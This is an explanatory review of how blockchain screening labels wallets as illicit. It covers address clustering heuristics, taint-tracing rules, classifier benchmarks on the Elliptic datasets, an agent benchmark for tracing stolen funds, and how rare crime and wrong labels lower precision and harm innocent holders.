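# Machine-learning money-laundering detection on public blockchains: privacy, error, discrimination and redress

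## How a wallet comes to be labelled illicit

Blockchain screening uses the public record of cryptocurrency payments to judge which payments and holders are connected to crime. Screening providers such as Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs sell these judgements as labels and risk scores. Their customers include police forces, exchanges (where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money) and companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens that keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Stablecoin issuers can usually freeze their tokens at a given address. An illicit label is a mark, or a score above some threshold, that ties an address or a transaction to crime. Such a label can help a theft victim recover stolen coins, but if it is wrong, it can cut an innocent person off from their savings.

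*The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas, 2025) puts thefts from blockchain platforms at $2.2 billion in 2024 and cites an estimate that $93 billion was laundered through cryptocurrencies between 2019 and 2023.

### What the ledger records

A public blockchain is a ledger that anyone can read, and many computers keep identical copies of it. Each entry, or transaction, moves an amount from one or more addresses to others. An address is a public identifier that can receive and hold funds, and anyone who knows its private key, a secret number, can spend them. People keep their keys in a wallet, which may be their own software or an account with a company. One wallet can control thousands of addresses, since new ones are free to make. The ledger shows addresses, amounts, fees and times, but not names.

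According to Möser, Böhme and Breuker's *Towards Risk Scoring of Bitcoin Transactions* (2014), conventional financial policing starts from known customers and can manage without a full picture of their payments, whereas Bitcoin investigators can see the payments but not the identities behind them. Payments between two customers of the same exchange, however, do not appear on the blockchain, because the exchange only changes its own books. In *Bitcoin Redux* (2018), Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues thought that such internal transfers had become the default.

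Bitcoin and Ethereum keep their accounts differently. A Bitcoin wallet holds separate lumps of money instead of a balance. Each lump is the unspent output of an earlier transaction, and the wallet must spend it whole. To pay someone 2 coins out of a lump of 9, the wallet creates a transaction with the 9 as its input and two outputs: 2 for the payee and 7 returned to the payer as change, often at a new address. Ethereum keeps a running balance for each address, as a bank does for each account, so a payment lowers one balance and raises another. There is no change, and an ordinary payment has a single sender. Most stablecoins run on blockchains that keep balances this way.

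### Why exchanges and issuers buy labels

Anti-money-laundering law requires a financial firm to identify its customers, monitor what they do, check them against sanctions lists, and send the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report when it suspects a crime. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) extended these duties to cryptocurrency exchanges in 2013. According to *Making Bitcoin Legal* (Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed, 2018), in practice the customer shows government photo identification and two utility bills, and most other countries have followed the American lead.

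An exchange can't tell from utility bills where a customer's coins came from. It has only the depositing address and the history behind it, which can run to many thousands of transactions. Few exchanges could interpret such a history unaided, so there is a market for labels. *Bitcoin Redux* also describes a less flattering motive, which is that exchanges want to be able to demonstrate that they exercised due diligence, and doubts that any banker really wants to learn that a client is a mafioso. A firm with that attitude cares more about having a report on file than about whether the report is accurate.

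American rules for stablecoin issuers are still being written. The GENIUS Act, the federal stablecoin law, takes effect on 18 January 2027. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a joint proposal from FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, would implement the Act's requirement that issuers be treated as financial institutions. Issuers would have to run an anti-money-laundering programme and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, have the technical means to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions. Identity checks would generally cover only "primary market" customers, those who deal directly with the issuer, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin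 Issuers*. A further proposal in June took the same approach, and the agencies provisionally rejected a "global" duty to check customers as unfeasible (Sanneh, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished its own stablecoin rule in October but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

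### The seed

Every label begins with someone learning, from outside the ledger, who controls an address. Police may seize a server and read the addresses in its database. A victim may publish the address where a thief or extortionist received the money. An investigator may do business with a service to learn which addresses it uses. Attribution means attaching a name or category to an address in any of these ways.

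Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013) used the last method on a large scale in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*. They made 344 transactions with mining pools, exchanges, wallet services, shops and gambling sites, and recorded the addresses at the other end. They also opened an account at Silk Road, then the best-known online drug market, which let them label its addresses without buying anything. This gave them 1,070 hand-tagged addresses. They collected more than 5,000 further tags that users had posted on a public website, and searched forums for addresses linked to thefts, but trusted these less than their own observations. The difference matters because a label from a forum post can look the same as one from a seized database by the time it reaches an exchange. Commercial providers work similarly. *Bitcoin Redux* describes their staff making many small payments into and out of exchanges and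 underground merchants, and terms of service that typically forbid customers to reverse-engineer the results.

### From one address to a cluster

A thousand tagged addresses are of little use on a ledger with millions. To label more, analysts group addresses into clusters that they infer are controlled by one party, and extend the tag on any member to the rest of its cluster.

The older of two main rules is the co-spend heuristic, also called the multi-input heuristic. If two addresses supply inputs to the same transaction, the rule assigns them to one owner, because whoever made the transaction needed the private keys of both. If A and B supply inputs to one transaction, and B and C to another, the rule puts all three in one cluster, even if A and C never appear in the same transaction. Meiklejohn and colleagues applied the rule to the 12 million addresses on Bitcoin in April 2013 and got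 about 5.6 million clusters. The rule can't link addresses through an ordinary Ethereum payment, which has only one sender.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, Harrigan and Fretter (2016), the latter an Elliptic employee, asked why such a crude rule works so well. They credit mostly the fact that people and companies reuse addresses and combine funds unnecessarily. Large services also produce enormous clusters involved in a great many payments, so identifying one cluster identifies a party to all of those payments. They also describe two failures. When several people deliberately pay in one shared transaction, called a CoinJoin, the rule treats them as a single owner. Mt. Gox, once the leading exchange, for a time let customers import their own private keys, which produced a cluster of more than 10 million addresses that no one party had controlled. Clusters normally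 grow by absorbing small ones, so the sudden merger of two big clusters is a sign of an error.

The second rule follows the change. If an analyst can tell which output of a transaction went back to the payer, that address joins the payer's cluster. Meiklejohn and colleagues treated an output as change when four conditions held:

- the address had never appeared on the ledger before;
- no other output of the transaction was new in this way;
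- the transaction was not one that creates new coins;
- none of the outputs went back to an address that had supplied an input.

Identifying change addresses relies on a guess about users' habits, which vary. The team had almost no independent knowledge of who owned which addresses, so they estimated the error rate by counting a label as wrong if a supposed one-time change address later received money again. By this measure, 13% of the labels were wrong. The rate fell to 1% when they allowed for the way a popular dice game returned winnings, and to 0.17% when they also waited a week before labelling an address.

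At 0.17%, the method still wrongly merged 1.6 million addresses into one cluster, including those of Mt. Gox, the wallet service Instawallet, the payment processor BitPay and Silk Road. Extending the Silk Road tag to the whole cluster would have labelled the addresses of BitPay, and of the merchants' customers it served, as belonging to a drug market. The researchers noticed the error, tightened the rule further and removed some links by hand. Their final clustering extended those 1,070 hand-made tags, together with the public ones, to more than 1.8 million addresses.

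Errors this rare do so much damage because one false link merges everything on either side of it. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, had the same problem with far better tools. They collected 35 million transactions whose change was identified later, when the owner spent it together with an address already in the cluster. On these they trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It found 82% of the change outputs, compared with 39% for a simple vote among older rules at the same error rate. They then applied the model to some 300 million other transactions with a 99% confidence threshold, at which it mistook a payment for change 0.044% of the time. If that rate held, about 130,000 payees were attached to the people who had paid them, and the clustering produced a single cluster of 224 million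 addresses.

Möser and Narayanan largely fixed this problem by blocking the merger of two clusters when the model was confident that one had paid the other. Seven wrongful pairings remained among 273 clusters with known labels, compared with 60 under a looser setting with a 1% error rate. Their test data also came from the co-spend rule, so it includes any mistakes that rule made. These results don't show how well commercial clusters match records of real ownership.

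A correct cluster identifies addresses under common control, but whoever controls them may not own the money in them. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that a wallet service controls the addresses it generates, although the money belongs to many separate customers. Even a correct label on the service is therefore weak evidence about any particular customer.

### How taint reaches a stranger

Even when a cluster is correctly labelled as a thief's, the stolen money soon mixes with other people's as the thief and later recipients spend it. Taint is the share of a payment that a chosen accounting rule traces back to the illicit source, and it varies greatly with the rule.

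Suppose a wallet receives 1 stolen coin, then 9 clean ones, and pays 2 coins to Ana. Under the "poison" rule, any stolen money taints the whole mixture, so all of Ana's payment is tainted. Under the "haircut" rule, each coin paid out carries the average taint of the mixture, so her payment is 10% tainted. Under "first in, first out" (FIFO), coins leave in the order they arrived, so Ana gets the stolen coin and one clean coin, and her payment is 50% tainted. If the 9 clean coins had arrived first, FIFO would give her two clean coins and her payment would have no taint.

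| Rule | Taint in Ana's 2 coins | Taint in the 8 left behind | Total tainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 2 coins (100%) | 8 coins | 10 coins |
| Haircut | 0.2 coin (10%) | 0.8 coin | 1 coin |
| FIFO, stolen coin first | 1 coin (50%) | none | 1 coin |
| FIFO, clean coins first | none (0%) | 1 coin | 1 coin |

The last column shows the problem with the poison rule, which has turned one stolen coin into ten. Möser, Böhme and Breuker, who set out the poison and haircut rules, give an example in which a theft of 7 bitcoin causes a loss of 20 bitcoin under poison, counting both the thief's money and other people's, but only 7 under haircut. They add that under poison, a person who combines savings into one transaction risks losing all of them if any part is later found to be tainted. Some time always passes between a theft and its appearance on a blacklist, so an honest person can accept the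 coins in the interval even after making every available check. They suggest a limitation period, after which nobody could blacklist a transaction.

On Bitcoin, the example also assumes that the wallet spent the two receipts together, in which case the order that counts is the order of inputs inside the transaction. If the wallet had paid Ana from the 9 alone, tracing by transaction would find no stolen money in her payment under any of the rules. Möser and colleagues saw this as a protection, since a saboteur who sends dirty coins to someone's published address does no harm until the victim spends them along with other funds. An Ethereum balance offers no such protection, because anything sent to it mixes with the existing funds immediately, even if the owner did not ask for it.

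The case for FIFO comes from English law. In Clayton's case, decided in 1816 after a bank had failed, the court matched withdrawals from an account to the earliest deposits. *Making Bitcoin Legal* and *Bitcoin Redux*, both from a Cambridge group, argued that courts already had a rule for mixed funds and that computer scientists had overlooked it. The group wrote software to apply the rule to the ledger up to 2016. For the theft of 46,653 bitcoin from the hosting company Linode in 2012, *Bitcoin Redux* reports that haircut tracing touched 93% of all addresses and FIFO 1.35%. The earlier paper had given almost 5% and 0.67% for the same theft. The two sets of percentages imply very different totals of addresses, about 55 million and 18 million, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In both papers, though, haircut tracing spreads a little taint over a large number of people, while FIFO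 concentrates it on far fewer.

That concentration greatly helps a theft victim who wants to find the coins, and FIFO can also trace a coin on offer back to its origins. But the paper's description of FIFO as "precise" can mislead, because once ten coins have merged there is no fact about which of them Ana received. FIFO settles who bears the loss by a convention with two centuries of legal use behind it, and whether Ana bears half the loss or none depends on an order of arrival that she had no part in. The paper also proposes replacing FIFO with poison for mixers, services that pool users' funds to hide which deposit paid for which withdrawal, on the ground that anyone using a mixer is on notice that something may be wrong. Every coin withdrawn by someone who used a mixer only for privacy would then be tainted.

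### From taint to a score

A provider rarely sells the bare taint figure. It sells a score or a category that combines taint with other signs. The idea goes back at least to Möser, Böhme and Breuker, who knew of no earlier attempt. They wanted to estimate the chance that a transaction which looks clean today would end up on a blacklist, and proposed several predictors: unusually large sums, coins that change hands unusually fast, links through clustering to addresses already listed, and patterns that resemble an effort to hide a trail. One predictor pointed the other way. Newly mined coins have no past, so a payment descended from them should be safer, and the authors measured this as

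X(t) = Σ (1 / 2^(i−1)) × C_i(t) / V_i(t), summed over i = 1 to 10,

where V_i is the total value of the transactions i steps back from transaction t, and C_i is the part of it that was freshly mined. Each step back counts half as much as the one before. A high X suggests clean money.

They tested the predictors by comparing transactions from three known thefts with randomly chosen transactions from about the same time. In the theft of 25,000 bitcoin from a user called Allinvain, the stolen coins scored as cleaner than the random ones (0.10 against 0.06), presumably because the victim had mined some of them. "Peeling chains", long runs of transactions that each pay out a little and pass the rest along, were no better as a predictor. Investigators associate them with laundering, but businesses also use them to pay many people from one wallet. Peeling chains preceded 63% of the theft transactions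 and 36% of the random ones in one case, 29% and 66% in another, and about a third of both in the last. Two of the three thefts involved fewer than ten transactions each. They concluded, reasonably, that they could not yet build a model with acceptable predictive power.

Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog on which the Cambridge researchers presented their work, described due-diligence services as replacing haircut tracing with machine learning, with results "still not satisfactory". For *Bitcoin Redux*, the group bought several reports on coins they had reason to suspect. One report rated a coin "medium risk" and gave two figures for illicit activity, 64% and 11%, without explaining either, although a significant part of the coin had been publicly reported stolen. Another service returned no scam alert for one of the main addresses of Cryptolocker, an extortion program. These purchases show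 that a report may give a number without saying what it means, but they cannot establish an error rate for any provider now, because they were few, were made in 2018 and covered coins chosen because they looked suspicious.

People in this market use "AI" for three kinds of tool, which go wrong in different ways. Fixed rules, such as the co-spend heuristic and the taint rules, always return the same answer from the same ledger and seeds, and anyone with both can retrace the steps. Statistical classifiers, such as the random forest above or a model that scores transactions for resemblance to past crimes, learn from labelled examples, so any faults in the labels carry over into their results. They output a probability, and the reason for a particular score can be hard to extract. Language-model agents use a text-generating model to decide what to look up, run other tools and write up the findings.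 An agent might collect the history of a flagged address and draft the case note. It can also write a fluent account of evidence that does not exist, a risk the other two kinds do not have, and it still relies on the clusters and scores that they produce.

Three measures describe how often these systems are wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that a system flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are illicit. Recall is the share of illicit items that the system flags. A system can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. For example, if 100 of 100,000 deposits are criminal, a screen with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 criminal deposits and flags 999 innocent ones, so its precision is about 8%. All three measures require an agreed definition of "illicit", and whether a payment like Ana's meets it depends on the taint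 rule.

### The threshold and what follows it

The provider's role usually ends with the score. When the Cambridge group asked one checking firm why it no longer published negative recommendations, the firm replied that these would not match every user's appetite for risk and that it left the decision to the user. The user here is the exchange, which decides by setting a threshold.

Suppose Ana sends her 2 coins to an exchange that stops any deposit more than 25% tainted. If the exchange's provider traces by haircut, the deposit goes through. If the provider uses FIFO or poison, the exchange stops it. Another exchange with a 5% threshold would stop it under haircut too. If a deposit exceeds the threshold, the exchange may ask Ana where the coins came from, hold them while staff investigate, refuse further business, or file a suspicious activity report that Ana will not see.

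A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens at an address even if the holder has never been its customer. Under the proposed American rules, the issuer's identity checks would generally not cover someone who bought the tokens from another holder. The issuer could therefore freeze a person's money while knowing only the address and its label.

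## Experiments on labelled transaction datasets

Most published evidence on whether software can recognise illicit transactions comes from a few public datasets. Researchers train a classifier on one part of a dataset, run it on the rest, and count how often its answers match the labels. Elliptic, a screening provider, labelled the datasets that researchers use most. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) reports that the paper introducing the first of these datasets had 1,154 citations on Google Scholar.

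### The Elliptic dataset

*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019), by a team at IBM, MIT and Elliptic, released a dataset of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions and 234,355 links between them. Each link represents money flowing from one transaction into the next. The dataset was a small sample of a network that then held about 438 million transactions, and Elliptic labelled less than a quarter of the sampled transactions.

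| Label | Transactions | Share of all | Share of labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 4,545 | 2% | 9.8% |
| Licit | 42,019 | 21% | 90.2% |
| Unknown | 157,205 | 77% | – |

The transactions date from January 2016 to October 2017 and form 49 snapshots, or time steps, about two weeks apart. Each snapshot covers less than three hours of activity, and no links connect the snapshots, so a laundering trail lasting a day would be cut off.

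Each transaction has 166 numbers, called features. The first 94 describe the transaction itself, including its time step, fee, amount, and numbers of inputs and outputs, and averages for the addresses involved. The other 72 summarise the neighbouring transactions, such as the largest and smallest fee among them. Elliptic rescaled the numbers and did not disclose what most of the features meant, to protect its intellectual property.

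A transaction is labelled illicit if its sender, the party controlling its input addresses, belongs to a category such as scams, malware, ransomware or terrorist organisations, and licit if the sender is, say, an exchange or a miner. A scammer's rent payment is therefore labelled illicit, but a scammer's withdrawal from an exchange is labelled licit because the exchange sends it. Elliptic's investigators assigned parties to categories using what Weber and colleagues call a "heuristics-based reasoning process". Elliptic did not publish the list of parties, so nobody outside the company can check a label, as Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*.

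### A random forest and a graph network

Weber and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the labels, including a random forest of 50 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the fee exceeds some amount or whether the transaction has more than two inputs. Training selects the questions that best separate illicit examples from licit ones. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest classifies a transaction by majority vote.

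A random forest uses only the features in a transaction's own row. A graph convolutional network (GCN) also uses the links, and repeatedly blends each transaction's numbers with those of its neighbours. One round of blending, called a layer, is

H^(l+1) = σ( Â H^(l) W^(l) ), where Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2).

H^(l) is a table with one row of numbers per transaction after l rounds, and H^(0) holds the original features. A is a grid with a 1 wherever two transactions are linked. Adding I, a grid with 1s on its diagonal, links every transaction to itself, so that each round includes its own numbers. D holds the number of links each transaction has, and dividing by its square root on both sides keeps heavily connected transactions from dominating the results. W^(l) is a table of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.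 The last layer turns the results into a probability for each class.

When two transactions are linked only to each other, each has two links, counting the one to itself, so every entry of Â is one half. If a feature is 0 for the first transaction and 1 for the second, the blending step gives both a value of 0.5 before the weights are applied. With two layers, as in the 2019 experiment, a transaction's score depends on others up to two links away.

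Scoring transactions partly by their links to other transactions is useful if criminals trade mostly with one another, but it also means that a person's score partly depends on what strangers do. *GuiltyWalker* (2021) improved its classifier by adding features based on the distance to known illicit transactions, but cautions that a path to an illicit transaction does not make a transaction illicit. Separate fairness tests are needed to determine whether this method burdens some groups of users more than others.

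### The 2019 scores

Weber and colleagues trained on the first 34 time steps and tested on the last 15. The table gives results for the illicit class. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), is high only when both precision (P) and recall (R) are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 0.404 | 0.593 | 0.481 |
| GCN | 0.812 | 0.512 | 0.628 |
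| GCN that also passes the original features to its output | 0.812 | 0.623 | 0.705 |
| EvolveGCN, whose weights change over time | 0.850 | 0.624 | 0.720 |
| Random forest | 0.956 | 0.670 | 0.788 |
| Random forest with the GCN's numbers added | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.796 |

The random forest beat every graph network tested. The test period had 1,083 illicit and 15,587 licit transactions. The random forest's scores imply that it caught about 726 of the illicit ones, missed about 357, and wrongly flagged about 33 licit ones.

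Accuracy, the share of all transactions classified correctly, is much less informative. The random forest's accuracy was 97.7%, but labelling every transaction licit would have scored 93.5%, which is higher than logistic regression's 93.1%.

Every method performed poorly after time step 43, when a dark market, an online market for illegal goods, closed. Weber and colleagues retrained the forest after each step, generously assuming that the true labels had arrived by then, but it still could not reliably find the new illicit transactions. According to Maganti's *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), the illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.1% at step 42 to 1.8% at step 43 and 0.3% at step 46. These figures are approximate, because the counts for individual steps add up to 14,650 transactions, not the 16,670 in the test period, but the drop is large either way. A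 plausible explanation for the poor performance is that the classifiers had mostly learned the transaction patterns of services that were active during training. An exchange relying on such a classifier could not have detected the change from the average score.

### Later researchers rerun the tests

The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest, because three papers from 2026 changed how to read them.

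Maganti compared a random forest with four neural networks, three of which used the links between transactions. The networks saw no transactions from the test period during training. The forest reached an F1 of 0.821, and the best graph network, GraphSAGE, reached 0.689, even though Maganti chose when to stop training the networks by looking at their scores on the test period, which should have raised those scores. Maganti presents this as overturning a consensus in favour of graph networks, but the forest was already ahead in Weber and colleagues' 2019 results, which gave it an F1 of 0.788, not the 0.64 that Maganti quotes. Maganti also found that shuffling the links at random raised GraphSAGE's F1 from 0.290 to 0.380, but 0.290 is so far below GraphSAGE's best score that this is weak evidence about a well-trained network.

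The forest that scored 0.821 had information that no exchange could have when a payment arrives. Šafář and colleagues worked out what 151 of the 166 features mean and identified every transaction in the dataset. Only the first 21 of the 94 supposedly local features describe the transaction itself. Nearly all the others summarise the histories of the addresses involved, which Elliptic computed once, some 87,000 blocks after the dataset ends. A classifier judging a payment from 2016 therefore has information about what its addresses did in 2018.

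The same address can also appear in both the training and the test period, with identical address features each time and usually the same label, because the label comes from the sending address. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising addresses it saw in training. Šafář and colleagues show that these leaks exist, but do not measure how much they raised classifiers' scores.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect on a related dataset, Elliptic++, which extends Elliptic's data from transactions to addresses. It has labels for 265,354 addresses, 5.4% of them illicit, and 55 features for each. Elmougy and Liu introduced it in *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* (2023) and reported an F1 of 0.845 for a random forest, but they split the addresses by their position in the file, not by date. Liang and colleagues rebuilt the features from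 the public ledger and reproduced that result. They then trained only on addresses that first appeared by 18 March 2017 and tested on later ones.

| Test | Forest precision | Forest recall | Forest F1 | Logistic regression F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 0.916 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.110 |
| Split by date | 0.381 | 0.196 | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Split by date, no future information in features | 0.407 | 0.228 | 0.291 | 0.285 |

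Splitting by date caused almost all of the fall. Removing future information changed the features of only 1.45% of the training addresses, and the small improvement in the last row is within the variation between runs. The illicit share was nearly the same in both periods, so it does not explain the fall. The forest had been matching addresses to others from the same weeks. On later addresses, about six in ten of its flags were wrong according to Elliptic's labels, and it missed more than three quarters of the illicit addresses.

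Liang and colleagues did not test any provider's product. They kept the original 50 trees and the default threshold to make the comparison fair, and a tuned model might do better. Their features also cover only the transactions in Elliptic's sample, whereas a provider can use an address's whole history. Their experiment does show that a published F1 of 0.85 may be almost useless for predicting how well a model will classify next month's addresses, so anyone offered such a figure should ask how the test data were chosen.

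### Elliptic2 and the shapes of laundering

Elliptic's researchers had by then moved on from single transactions. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (Bellei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes Elliptic2, a much larger dataset they released with colleagues at IBM and MIT. It covers a year of Bitcoin activity as a network of 49 million clusters joined by 196 million links. It labels 121,810 small groups of connected clusters, or subgraphs, with 2,763 (about 2%) marked suspicious and the rest licit.

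A subgraph counts as suspicious if it lies on a path of up to six steps from a cluster that Elliptic considers illicit to one that it considers licit, such as an exchange. The reasoning is that criminals moving money towards an exchange leave a recognisable pattern of transactions. This works only if the money keeps the same owner along the path, so the researchers stopped following a path where a change of owner seemed likely, for instance at a busy unidentified cluster. They also left out any subgraph that lay on both a suspicious and a licit path. This makes the training data cleaner, but it excludes the people most at risk of a wrong label, whose transactions connect to both honest and criminal money.

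Bellei and colleagues tested a graph network called GLASS on a randomly chosen tenth of the subgraphs. It flagged 245 of the 291 suspicious subgraphs (84% recall) and 765 of the 11,890 licit ones, so its precision was 24%. The paper's headline F1 for GLASS, 0.933, is averaged over both classes and here equals accuracy. Labelling every subgraph licit would have scored 0.976. Liang and colleagues' objection to Elliptic++ also applies here, because the split was random.

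The most valuable part of the paper is a check on unlabelled cases. Bellei and colleagues gave an exchange 52 flagged subgraphs that ended in deposits to its customers, and the exchange compared them with its own records. It found that 14 of the 52 accounts were potentially involved in illicit activity, including 8 that it had definitively tied to money laundering or fraud. Fewer than 0.1% of all its accounts had such a tie, so a flagged account was at least 150 times as likely as an average account to have one. This is evidence for screening because the exchange used identity checks and other records that were not part of the model's input.

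The same check also shows that a single flag is weak evidence. The exchange had no evidence against the other 38 customers. Bellei and colleagues say that some of them may have been criminals it had not caught, but an exchange that froze accounts based on the model's flags alone would have frozen all 52. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose the 52, and the exchange did not review a matching group of unflagged accounts as carefully.

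Some of the paper's other confirmations are weaker. At least sixty flagged subgraphs received their money from a mixer, and at least a hundred from a bot for anonymous trading. Bellei and colleagues count these as support for the model, although people also use such services for privacy. They also count the peeling chains in many flagged subgraphs, but acknowledge that people use these for privacy too.

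### Letting a model label its own training data

Most transactions have no label, and one response is to use a classifier to label them. Smolenkova, Larionov and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Quality over Quantity* on Bitcoin transactions that they call shared-send mixers. They trained a classifier on labelled transactions, applied it to unlabelled ones, added its highest-confidence predictions to the training set as pseudo-labels, and trained it again. This is a form of semi-supervised learning.

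Smolenkova and colleagues started with 163 million transactions, 4.6 million of them labelled. About 12% of the labelled transactions were illicit. The best model, a set of decision trees called XGBoost, had a precision of 0.900, a recall of 0.797 and an F1 of 0.845 before pseudo-labelling, which adds a model's predictions to its training data as if they were true labels. This added 1.36 million illicit transactions and 8.6 million licit ones, so roughly three quarters of the illicit examples in the second round of training were labelled by the model itself. Its F1 then fell slightly, to 0.841. Smolenkova and colleagues write that pseudo-labelling consistently improved on the first round, but in their tables only one of the three tree-based models, CatBoost, gained from it.

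Features based on clustering addresses by reused cryptographic keys raised F1 by one to three points, but features based on one-time change addresses gave no benefit and sometimes lowered the score. The change-address rule once put Silk Road and a payment processor in the same cluster.

The label definitions deserve more attention than the scores, because two classifiers with the same F1 may be finding different things. Smolenkova and colleagues count any transaction with more than one input address and more than one output address as a shared-send mixer. That includes an ordinary payment from a wallet that draws on two addresses and takes change at a new one. They also treat a transaction as illicit if any address on either side has an illicit tag. Under that rule, a victim's ransom payment is illicit, whereas under Elliptic's 2019 rule its label would depend only on who sent it. Smolenkova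 and colleagues also split their data at random, so they did not test their score of 0.845 with a split by date, which lowered the nearly identical score for Elliptic++.

### Agents that trace stolen funds

Investigators start from a theft and decide, step by step, which payments to follow, whereas classifiers score items they are given. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can do the investigators' task. It contains 24 real incidents from 2018 to 2025, mostly thefts, with 5.05 million transfer records from Ethereum. An agent receives a few known transfers, queries the records through a set of tools for up to 50 rounds, and submits a list of the transfers it attributes to the case.

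Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent averaged 80.8% precision and 59.7% recall across the cases, with one run per case. In half of the cases, at least 95% of the transfers it submitted were correct. In the Vulcan Forged case, it submitted 712 transfers, all of them correct. It left out some payments, as a careful human analyst would have, because mixing with other funds had made it unclear whether they still contained stolen money.

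Despite these averages, the agent failed badly in some cases. In a case labelled ATO, only 51 of the 333 transfers it submitted belonged to the case. In the Bitpoint case, 49 of 648 did, a precision of 7.6%. Fu and colleagues also scored the addresses, and these scores matter more for bystanders because companies freeze addresses. In those two cases, only about 1% of the addresses on the agent's lists belonged there. In the three largest cases, by contrast, the agent's precision stayed above 85%, but it found less than 2% of the relevant transfers because it stopped with most branches unexplored.

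An agent's report may not reveal which kind of case it is. The small share of relevant transfers in the Bitpoint case, at 0.7% the lowest of any case, may not explain the agent's poor result there, because the agent reached 94% precision on the theft from the exchange Bybit, where the share was also low, at 7.6%. Fu and colleagues took their correct answers from two earlier tracing studies, which relied on public reports and known incident addresses, so the scores measure agreement with those studies' tracing. In one case the agent lost credit for omitting 192 transfers of zero value. A transfer can belong to a case even if the person who received it did nothing wrong.

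### When crime is rare

Almost all of these tests use data with a far higher share of illicit transactions than an exchange or stablecoin issuer would see. About 10% of the labelled transactions in Elliptic are illicit, as are 12% of those in the mixer study. These figures cannot establish the illicit share in the whole network, because transactions are labelled only when somebody has a reason to label them. Smolenkova and colleagues nevertheless argue that their 12% reflects the real composition of mixing on Bitcoin.

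The difference has a large effect on precision. If p is the illicit share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r p / ( r p + f (1 − p) ).

The table applies the illustrative classifier from the earlier deposits example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, to two groups with the same number of criminals. These rates do not describe any product.

| Group | Illicit | Innocent | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
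|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 items, 10% illicit | 1,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 wallets, 0.1% illicit | 1,000 | 999,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The classifier performs equally well in both rows and catches 900 criminal wallets in each, but the second group has 111 times as many innocent wallets that it might flag by mistake. Keeping precision at 91% in that group would require a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one innocent wallet in 11,000.

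The 2019 random forest had a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, much lower than in this example. If 0.1% of wallets were illicit and the model kept that rate and its 67% recall, its precision would fall from 96% to about 24%. The precision of GLASS, which has a false-positive rate of 6.4%, would fall from 24% to just over 1%.

The exchange that checked 52 accounts found a much higher proportion of bad ones than that last figure. Precision depends on who is being screened and where the threshold is set. Money that has already followed a suspicious-looking path is more likely to be illicit than deposits in general. A provider can also raise its threshold to flag fewer people, accepting that it will miss more crime. An exchange still can't rely on a benchmark for the precision among its own customers; it has to investigate a sample of its own flags.

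Conventional finance has the same problem. Weber and colleagues cite industry false-positive rates "upwards of 90%", presumably meaning that more than 90% of alerts are false, since no bank flags 90% of its innocent customers. They wanted better classifiers partly because crude screening leads companies to turn away poor people, immigrants and refugees. If a classifier cut false alerts without missing more crime, these groups would be among the first to benefit, which is a serious argument for continuing the research.

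### Wrong labels

All the calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. NSDPI's *Quantifying the Mislabeling Penalty in Cryptocurrency Networks* (2025), a study from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, simulated analysts who make different kinds of mistakes, including mistakes that are correlated across connected parts of a network, and measured the effect on models trained with their labels. Under some of these error models, labelling illicit nodes as innocent mostly reduced recall, while labelling innocent nodes as illicit mostly reduced precision, because a model trained on such labels flags more people like those wrongly marked as criminals.

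Because illicit transactions are rare, labelling licit transactions as illicit contaminates the training data more than the reverse error. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the labels in each class of Elliptic's 2019 dataset were wrong. About 420 licit transactions would be labelled illicit, and they would make up roughly one in twelve of the transactions with that label. Only about 45 illicit transactions would be labelled licit, among some 42,000 others.

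The Virginia team also studied active learning, which saves analysts' time by sending them only the examples the model is least certain about. NSDPI's *An AI Algorithm to Identify Illicit Actors in Financial Transaction Networks* describes these as the most confusing and therefore the most informative. When analysts sometimes made mistakes, more labels improved performance only up to a point, after which it declined. One likely reason is that examples that are hard for a model to classify are often hard for people too. The institute's summary reports the direction of these effects but gives no figures.

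Unlabelled items are another source of error. Luo, Poursafaei and Liu (2023) note in *Towards Improved Illicit Node Detection with Positive-Unlabelled Learning* that some studies treat a random sample of these items as normal. Any undiscovered criminals in the sample then count as innocent, so correctly flagging one is scored as a mistake, which makes the classifier look worse than it is.

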